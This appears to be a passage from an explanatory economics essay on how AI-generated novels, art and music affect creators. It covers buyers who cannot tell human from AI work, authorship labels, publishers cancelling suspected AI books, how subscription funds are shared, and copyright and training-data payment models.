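| 10 | 100 | $4.55 | 0 |

Ninety of the 100 writers leave even though no reader has stopped valuing human novels. They would leave sooner if there were more AI novels. With 900 AI novels on sale at the start, readers would offer only $4.60, and the same 90 writers would leave at once.

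The damage depends on the gap between $10 and $4, and the real gap for ordinary e-books is probably much smaller. The payment experiments found a human premium of no more than about 15% for the ending of a short story. If an AI novel is worth $5 and a human one $5.75, readers who can't tell them apart will offer $5.38 when half are human. Even if almost every novel were AI-written, the offer would fall only to about $5, so a human author would lose at most the human premium, or 13% of what a recognizably human novel could fetch. Competition is a much bigger threat to writers of ordinary genre fiction than readers' inability to tell who wrote a book.

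Readers also have some information about the books they buy, since they can try a sample, read reviews, and return to authors they liked. Akerlof mentioned brand names and guarantees as ways to counter the lemons problem, and an established author's name works as both. The problem is therefore worst for beginners, whose names readers don't yet know.

### What shoppers can find out

Amazon doesn't show shoppers what authors tell it about their use of AI. Authors must report AI-generated text and images, even if heavily edited, but not AI used for brainstorming or editing. They have little reason to tell readers themselves, and *Entangled Text* reports that Hart advises other authors who use AI to keep quiet about it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* points out that none of the Kindle novels with substantial AI text in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed it.

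That September 2026 paper looked at how readers cope without labels by analyzing 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 nonfiction Amazon bestsellers. Only 4.4% of the reviews accused the book of being AI-written, though the share was 35% for books about generative AI. Some reviewers had good evidence, such as one who wrote that a gardening book's author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. But of the 36 accusations the study could classify, seven gave no evidence, and the most common evidence was the style of the prose.

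Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Readers evidently use "AI-generated" as an insult for any author's writing that they find dull or formulaic.

The accusations had no detectable effect on sales rank. Accused books had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, against 7 for the others (lower is better). One accused book, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews, although half of its prominent critical reviews mentioned AI. But the study covered only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book whose sales an accusation had ruined.

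Buyers are no better at telling whether a person made a picture, since they tend to believe that a person made whatever they like best. Chen and colleagues found that even among those who disliked AI art most in Scott Alexander's test, 43% of the favorites they believed to be human-made were AI pictures. If they had tried to buy only human work, many of them would have bought AI pictures.

Expertise helped only a little. People who called themselves art experts got 66.9% of the pictures right, against 59% for those who knew nothing about art. When participants each named the picture they were most certain a person had made, 30% of their choices were AI-generated.

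### Certificates and labels

A trustworthy label would solve Akerlof's problem. In January 2025 the Authors Guild launched its Human Authored certificate, a logo that authors can print on a book after declaring that a person wrote the text. It permits minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking. The guild keeps a public register and owns the trademark, so it can act against false claims, but it relies on the author's declaration when it issues the certificate. A British company, Books by People, instead certifies publishers after asking how they check manuscripts and testing some of their books.

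A label loses value as more people lie. In the lemons example, a label that everyone believed would raise the price of a human novel from $7 to $10. If all 100 human novels and 20 of the 100 AI novels carry the label, a labeled novel is worth $9 on average, enough to keep the writer who needs $8. If every AI novel carries it too, the price falls back to $7. The sellers of AI novels gain as much from the label as the writers do, so the label needs a penalty or a check that makes lying unattractive.

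The law could require labels on AI work instead. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, and it covers much less creative work than many people assume. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. People who publish deepfakes, meaning pictures, audio or video that could pass for a record of something real, must tell the audience that AI made or altered them. In an obviously artistic or fictional work, they can do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

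The rule for text covers only writing meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts anything that a person has reviewed and an editor or publisher takes responsibility for. A seller can therefore publish an AI-generated romance in Europe, and usually an AI-generated illustration of a dragon, without telling readers that AI made it. The hidden marks may help shops and libraries sort pictures, but they work less well for novels because rewriting a text can remove a mark that depends on word choice.

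### Cancelled novels

Publishers have recently treated human authorship as very valuable. Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025, and early readers liked it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette released it in Britain that fall and planned a US edition for spring 2026. Readers had complained for months that the prose seemed AI-written, but Hachette cancelled the book only in March 2026, after The New York Times presented evidence of AI use. Ballard denies using AI and blames a friend who edited the book, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026).

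The researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that publishers who restrict AI are usually responding more to the market than to ethics. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) adds that cancelling a book looks like a finding of guilt but may reflect only doubt, partly because US copyright requires a human author.

A publisher might cancel a novel even if it thinks the author is very probably innocent. Suppose it expects to make $500,000 from the novel if nothing goes wrong and to lose $4.5 million, including damage to its reputation, if a scandal follows. It does better to cancel once the chance of a scandal exceeds 10%.

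In July 2026 the first-time novelist Jerry Falade lost a two-book deal with Macmillan's Minotaur imprint, reportedly worth $2.4 million (SmarterArticles, *Guilty Until Proven Human*, 2026). Minotaur had outbid 13 other publishers, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade's agents withdrew the crime novel because they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" (Plagiarism Today, *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations*, 2026). One agent said Falade had given conflicting answers about AI. Falade denies using it to write the book and cites dated drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages as proof.

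The manuscript did not change between the auction and the withdrawal, so most of its market value depended on who had written it. This effect is much larger than in the payment experiments, probably because the buyers are different. A reader who pays $5 for an AI novel by mistake loses very little, but a publisher risks a public scandal and a book that anyone may be free to copy.

### A bestseller under suspicion

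The case of the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien gives some idea of how readers react. By early September 2026, his first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, had won three awards and was competing for about a dozen more, including France's most prestigious, the Prix Goncourt, according to Joseph's *"This was it or die" by Thélyson Orélien up for a dozen awards* (2026). It was also selling well. Accusations of AI use and, separately, of plagiarism followed, and in October the novel dropped out of the running for the Goncourt. *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that sales slowed and Orélien stopped trying to assemble proof of authorship.

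Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, then ended the relationship. It said traces in the novel's file metadata showed that AI had played a part in the writing (Fabris, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*, 2026), but conceded that it did not know how large a part (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, *KI-Streit um Bestseller*, 2026). Orélien still maintains that "the book was written by me" (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026, in French). On November 13 the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled a translation planned for spring 2027 (Knipphals, *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen*, 2026).

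The slowdown in sales fits the idea that readers of literary fiction care who wrote a book, but it is weak evidence. The plagiarism accusations and the loss of the Goncourt's publicity could each have reduced sales, and many novels sell more slowly after their first weeks anyway. The prizes are more informative. Several juries honored or shortlisted the novel, so any AI-written passages did not stop expert readers from admiring the text.

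### How authors try to prove their innocence

Authors accused of using AI usually offer their drafts as evidence. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a British publisher ran it through the AI detector Pangram. The cancelled deals included a two-book contract in Germany and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that O'Connor Mertens says she did not use AI and that her drafts, handwritten notes and research can prove it.

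O'Keefe had already seen eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. In a letter to colleagues that Kathleen Schmidt reposted, the agent wrote that significant doubts about the novel remained. Schmidt asked why Pangram had flagged the book when two other detectors had not. In tests, Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated, but a single mistake can end a first novelist's career if no other evidence can outweigh it.

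Drafts are weak evidence that a person wrote a book because AI can write ten of them for less than $200. Good proof has to be much easier for an honest author to provide than for a dishonest one to fake. Dated messages to friends are better evidence than saved drafts because they are hard to backdate. Testimony from an editor who watched the book develop over several years is also better evidence.

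Illustrators face the same problem. The publisher Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that somebody had used generative AI to make it, which the contracts with the author and the artist prohibited. Two other artists had spotted the signs and commented on Instagram, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026). Andrews now plans to ask for the project files of every commissioned picture. These record the picture's separate layers and are harder to fake than a finished image, though that may change as models improve.

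Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, told KERA that the honor system is broken, and expects publishers to combine software, human judgment and closer relationships with their authors. Those relationships take time, and publishers already have them with their longtime authors. Publishers have the least reason to trust beginners, who have to earn that trust with a first manuscript.

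## If works become cheap, who ends up with the money?

When people subscribe to a library instead of buying single works, the company that runs it decides how to share the money. Amazon says an author's payment from Kindle Unlimited depends on their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listen to. Music services commonly divide their money by share of plays.

### Sharing a fixed fund

Suppose 100 novels share a monthly fund of $50,000, and subscribers read 100,000 pages of each. The fund pays half a cent a page, so each novel earns $500. The library then adds 100 AI novels.

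| | Total pages read | Rate per page | Pages read of each original novel | Payment to each original novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI novels | 10 million | 0.5 cents | 100,000 | $500 |
| People read the AI novels on top of their usual reading | 20 million | 0.25 cents | 100,000 | $250 |
| People switch half of their reading to the AI novels | 10 million | 0.5 cents | 50,000 | $250 |
| People switch 5% of their reading | 10 million | 0.5 cents | 95,000 | $475 |
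| People read more, and the fund doubles | 20 million | 0.5 cents | 100,000 | $500 |

When people read the AI novels on top of their usual reading, the original authors lose half their income without losing any readers. This couldn't happen in a bookshop, where buying an extra novel takes no money from other authors. When people instead replace half of their usual reading with AI novels, the authors lose just as much, but the rate per page stays the same. Self-published authors follow that rate closely from month to month, but they can't learn from it whether AI books are taking their readers.

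The payments depend on how much people read the AI novels, not on how many there are, so adding a million that nobody opened would leave every payment at $500.

Other ways of dividing the money change which authors lose income. Audible, Amazon's audiobook service, splits each member's payment among the books that member listened to (Caron 2026, *Kindle+ for Authors*). Under that rule, an AI romance can take money only from books that share its listeners. In a common fund, by contrast, a few subscribers who read AI romances all day also reduce what crime writers earn.

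### The Kindle Unlimited fund since 2022

Amazon decides the size of the fund each month, and it has made the fund much larger. The table uses the monthly records in Written Word Media's *kdp global fund payouts* up to mid-2025. The 2026 figures come from Amazon and from Breed, in *Kindle Unlimited or wide?*

| Period | Average monthly fund | Average US rate per page |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $43.5 million | 0.45 cents |
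| 2023 | $47.9 million | 0.42 cents |
| 2024 | $53.7 million | 0.43 cents |
| January to June 2025 | $56.7 million | 0.43 cents |
| May to August 2026 | $67.7 million | 0.47 cents |

Written Word Media calculated these rates. The 2024 average leaves out December because the published figure is an obvious typing error. The rate varies a lot from month to month, rising from 0.42 cents in July 2026 to 0.52 cents in August, from a fund of $66 million.

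From May–August 2022 to the same months of 2026, a comparison that avoids seasonal differences, the fund grew by 53% and the rate per page by about 7%. US consumer prices rose by more than 10% over those years, so authors now earn slightly less per page after inflation. That loss is small given that monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled over the same period.

Dividing the fund by the US per-page rate gives a rough count of the pages read. *Kindle Unlimited October 2022 KDP Select Fund edges up while readership rises* uses this method and calls it entirely unofficial. By this count, subscribers read about 44% more pages in the summer of 2026 than in the summer of 2022. The estimate assumes Amazon pays the US rate in every country, so it could be fairly inaccurate.

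Part of the extra money came from Amazon raising the US subscription price from $9.99 to $11.99 in 2023. The rest probably came from new subscribers. *Amazon introduces a completely redesigned Kindle family* (Keith, 2026) reports three years of double-digit growth and more than 720 billion pages read in 2025, but doesn't specify what grew.

The fund has grown by half since 2022, so an author whose share of the pages fell by a third over that time could still earn the same number of dollars. Amazon doesn't report how much of the fund goes to AI books. In the genre fiction that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, novels with substantial AI text reached about 20% of copies sold by mid-2026. If such books also took 20% of the fund, all other authors together would still receive about 23% more than in 2022, before inflation. That money would be spread over more books, so the average book could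 easily earn less.

An author can also earn less when a reader borrows a book instead of buying it. Breed calculates that a subscriber who finishes a 400-page novel earns its author about $1.88, while a sale of the same book at $4.99 earns about $3.49. If cheap AI books lead more readers to subscribe and borrow instead of buying, authors could lose income even if the page rate stays the same.

The fund now has to cover audiobooks too. On October 22, 2026, Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ and added audiobooks for US members. The price stayed at $11.99, and some of the new audiobooks have AI narration, according to Giret (2026), in *Amazon Kindle Unlimited Becomes Kindle+, Adds More Audiobooks*. Caron reports that Amazon has told some authors it is adding money for audio, but not how much or for how long. If Amazon adds too little, listening will lower the rate for reading, as in the second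 row of the invented example.

### AI songs on Deezer

AI-generated tracks can be uploaded in large numbers but get few plays. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer, a French music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, but account for only 1% to 3% of plays.

AI tracks get an even smaller share of the money than of the plays. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically upload songs and have software play them over and over to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fake. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music is 0.3% of all plays.

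Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, which is a more likely reason people avoid AI songs than being able to hear the difference. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from a real one. Since July 2026, Deezer has also deleted AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, a Hungarian news report.

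The comparison also makes AI songs look less popular than they are, because it compares new uploads with plays of every song on Deezer, old and new. Most new songs by people get few plays too. A fairer test would compare AI tracks with human tracks uploaded in the same month, but Deezer's figures don't allow that.

AI songs reach many listeners in small amounts. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These people came from other services, where AI tracks may be easier to come across. Yet 74% of streaming users in the survey believed they had no such tracks. AI music could still earn very little if it accounts for only one track in a playlist of hundreds.

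AI novels have done much better on Amazon than AI songs have on Deezer. Amazon doesn't label AI books for shoppers, which is nearly the opposite of Deezer's policy. Books and songs differ in too many other ways to prove that the policies caused the gap. But a company that runs a subscription clearly has some control over where the money goes, since it chooses what to recommend and which plays to pay for.

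### Readers who make their own stories

A reader who can generate a good novel at home doesn't need an author, a shop or a book subscription. This is a bigger threat to novelists than AI books on Amazon, because labeling and curation by sellers can't help when the reader isn't buying a book. The money could go to the company that runs the generator, or the reader could keep it.

The companies earn much less from these uses than their popularity suggests. According to the complaint that Disney and Universal filed against Midjourney in June 2025, it had about 21 million users and made $300 million in 2024, or about $14 per user. Character.AI, where people make up stories in conversation with invented characters, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and expected to reach annual revenue of around $50 million. That is $2.50 per user, compared with $144 for a year of Kindle Unlimited.

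General chatbots probably produce far more stories and pictures than these specialists. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) classified 1.4% of messages as requests for fiction and 4.2% as requests for an image. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, which would mean about 36 million fiction messages and 110 million image messages a day. Many of the fiction messages must have been school exercises, jokes or corrections to an earlier draft, so people read far fewer stories than that for pleasure. Nobody pays separately for the stories or images, so it is impossible to say how much of ChatGPT's revenue they bring in.

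After OpenAI released its new image model in March 2025, users made more than 700 million pictures in about a week. At Shutterstock's current average of $1.74 a download, that many stock pictures would cost $1.2 billion, nearly twice what its content business now takes in a year, so most of the pictures, like Murphy's bowling cartoon, can't have replaced a purchase. But a small fraction of 700 million is enough to hurt a stock library, and Shutterstock's downloads have fallen by a fifth in a year.

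Generated novels are less likely to be read in addition to other books, because reading time is limited. Heavy readers who switched to them would buy or borrow almost one fewer book for each generated novel they read. There is little sign of this so far. Kindle Unlimited subscribers seem to read more pages than in 2022, although they might have read even more if chatbots didn't exist. None of the usage figures track individual readers, so we can't tell from them whether people who generate stories buy fewer novels.

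If readers do switch, competition will probably stop the generator companies from keeping most of the money that authors lose. Several companies sell models that can generate the text of a novel, and a cheap model does it for six cents. Readers can move between these companies without giving up a favorite author or an unfinished series. The companies therefore compete more like the two websites selling *Pride and Prejudice* than like two novelists, so most of the saving should go to readers. A company could keep more of it if its model wrote much better than the others or kept a record of a reader's tastes.

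### Who owns a generated novel?

A novelist can charge far more than marginal cost because copyright stops anyone else from selling the same text. In the United States, a novel written entirely by AI has no copyright, so rival sellers can legally undercut one another on the same text, as they can with Austen's novels.

In the leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a machine as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. agreed in March 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand in March 2026 by declining to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had named only the machine.

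The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with current technology, writing prompts is not enough to earn copyright, however detailed they are, because the model still determines how the idea is expressed. Copyright covers any text that a person wrote, and a person's creative selection, arrangement or editing of the model's output. The day after the report came out, the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey had assembled by repeatedly choosing parts of an AI picture and having the software redo them. The registration covers Keirsey's selection and arrangement but not the individual AI-made parts.

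Under this approach, Coral Hart would own the outlines and character descriptions she writes, and perhaps some of the editing, but not the sentences a model produced. A rival could in principle strip out her contributions and sell the rest.

The lack of copyright on AI-written text probably lowers prices less than you'd expect from the law alone. Authors who use AI don't reveal which passages a model wrote, so anyone who copies a whole book risks copying human-written passages that are protected. Copying also saves very little money when generating a new novel costs about $19. Hits are an exception, because a legal copy of the AI novel that took in $643,000 in its first year would be worth much more than another unknown title. The author of a hit also has the most to lose if evidence of AI writing comes out.

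Copyright protects the words of a human author's novel, but anyone may write a new novel in the same style or with a similar kind of plot. It therefore does not stop thousands of lawful substitutes.

### Is a flood of lawful books a legal harm?

Authors have asked US courts to stop AI companies from training models on their books without permission. The companies reply that this is fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors, and the fourth is the effect on the market for the copyrighted work. Courts have usually measured that effect by the sales lost to copies that replace the original, or by lost license fees. Under the newer theory of market dilution, a judge would also count the sales an author loses to AI books that copy none of the author's sentences.

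The Copyright Office supported this theory in another report, released in draft in May 2025. It reasoned that the law refers to any effect on the market, and gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones the model was trained on. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

Two federal judges in California disagreed about it the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. He held that copyright law isn't meant to protect authors from that kind of competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

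Chhabria expected dilution to decide many future cases. He thought it would hurt sales of ordinary romance and spy novels more than sales of famous authors' books, but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. In the free-entry example, too, the most popular titles lose least. Meta won anyway, because the 13 authors who sued presented no useful evidence that its model was diluting the market for their books.

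Chakrabarty and colleagues had this gap in mind when they measured dilution on Amazon, and the fall in revenue per novel that they found is much better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had. But the researchers don't know which company's model wrote each book, so no single company is clearly responsible. A company could also argue that a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have caused the same dilution, in which case copying the authors' books did not cause the harm. Authors would have a stronger case against a company that trained a model on their own works, since readers in the blind tests liked AI writing much more after that kind of training.

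Courts have not resolved the question. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Market Design for AI* that judges who decide the wider issue of fair use case by case leave both creators and AI companies unsure of their rights. This gives both sides a reason to settle. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, for downloading pirated copies. Judge Alsup had ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the settlement does not mean that authors will be paid whenever a model is trained on their books.

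### What if AI companies had to pay?

Some companies already pay for training data. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $5,000 per book for a three-year license, split equally between author and publisher. The author's $2,500 is a modest bonus for a novelist who received a $40,000 advance. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that a general right to payment would have effects its supporters may not expect.

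Dai and colleagues conclude that even if creators own their data and an AI company has to buy it, creators would put too little effort into their work, because one large buyer can hold the price down.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each unit of quality in a story is worth $10 to the AI company, and a writer offered $p per unit supplies p units. The company and the writer together gain most at a price of $10, when the writer supplies 10 units, but the company then makes no profit. Its profit is p × (10 − p), which is highest at $5, so it offers $5 and gets only 5 units. The writer accepts because there is nowhere else to sell the story.

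The most original creators lose the most. The AI company in the model prefers representative data, since a typical story resembles many others. Dai and colleagues call this an "originality penalty". It runs against the argument that rare things keep their price. A novel unlike any other may be worth a lot to readers, but a company buying training data doesn't pay in proportion to that value.

Over time, a good AI model can also make its later versions worse. As creators rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the company trains the next version on that narrower work. In the theoretical model, this can happen even if the company keeps buying new human work.

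Dai and colleagues propose an organization that bargains for all creators together, much as music-licensing societies do for songwriters. It could refuse the $5 offer on everyone's behalf, then divide the money according to how much each person's work contributes, which would remove the penalty on originality. To do this, the organization would need to know how much effort every creator made and how much that effort improved the AI. Dai and colleagues assume it has this information, and describe their design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. In practice, measuring what one novel adds to a model trained on millions of texts would be very hard.

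The second model comes from *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). It describes a platform that sells people's pictures and also runs an image generator trained on them, as the stock libraries Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do.

Invented numbers make its equations easier to follow. Two photographers have different styles, and the tastes of 1,000 customers are spread evenly along a line between them. The weaker photographer's pictures are worth $6 to the customer whose taste they match best, and the better photographer's are worth $8 to theirs. A picture is worth $1 less for every 100 customers farther along the line. The AI can match anyone's taste exactly, and its pictures are worth $7, the average of $6 and $8, to every customer. Photographers receive 40% of what their own pictures sell for, and the weaker one leaves if this comes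 to less than $200. In the second column, the library must also split 40% of its AI revenue equally between the photographers.

| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Pictures sold by the weaker photographer | 100 | 0 |
| Pictures sold by the better photographer | 300 | 50 |
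| AI pictures sold | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker photographer's income | $200 | $1,330 |
| Better photographer's income | $600 | $1,480 |
| Library's income | $5,400 | $4,215 |
| Consumer surplus | $500 | $13 |

If the library doesn't pay photographers for training, it would like to charge more than $5 for their pictures, because customers put off by the higher price would buy an AI picture instead, and the library keeps all of that money. But the weaker photographer would then earn less than $200 and leave, taking away pictures that the AI needs. To prevent this, the library keeps the price of human pictures low enough for them to sell.

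The weaker photographer now earns $1,330 from training data and so has no reason to leave, even without selling anything. The library can therefore raise the price to $7.50 and move customers to the AI, which displaces far more human work than before even though it is no better or cheaper. If the AI improved until its pictures were worth $8, the better photographer would also sell nothing, but each photographer would receive $1,600.

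Photographers gain from this and customers lose. Total surplus rises because more people get a picture that suits them exactly, but the library charges AI customers everything the picture is worth to them. Luo and colleagues find the same pattern in general, and it holds even when writing prompts takes moderate effort. The pattern may not hold if the library pays according to how much each person's pictures improve the AI, because a photographer who contributes little may then earn too little to stay.

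The result depends on whether losing one photographer hurts the library. The model has only two, and losing either ruins the AI. In a library with hundreds of thousands of contributors, losing almost any one of them would make little difference, so the threat to leave, which protects sales in the first column, would be weak unless many left together. The model also applies poorly to a company such as Midjourney, which doesn't sell photographers' work and so can't raise its price.

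The size of the payments is uncertain as well. Customers in the example pay $7 for an AI picture because the library's AI is much better than anything they could use elsewhere. If another generator made an equally good picture for 12 cents, the library couldn't charge much more than that, and 40% of its AI revenue would be very little. The steep fall in Shutterstock's data revenue suggests that licensing data to AI developers may not provide steady income either. A photographer who gave up selling pictures to live on training payments would depend on a price that competition between AI companies could also push toward zero.
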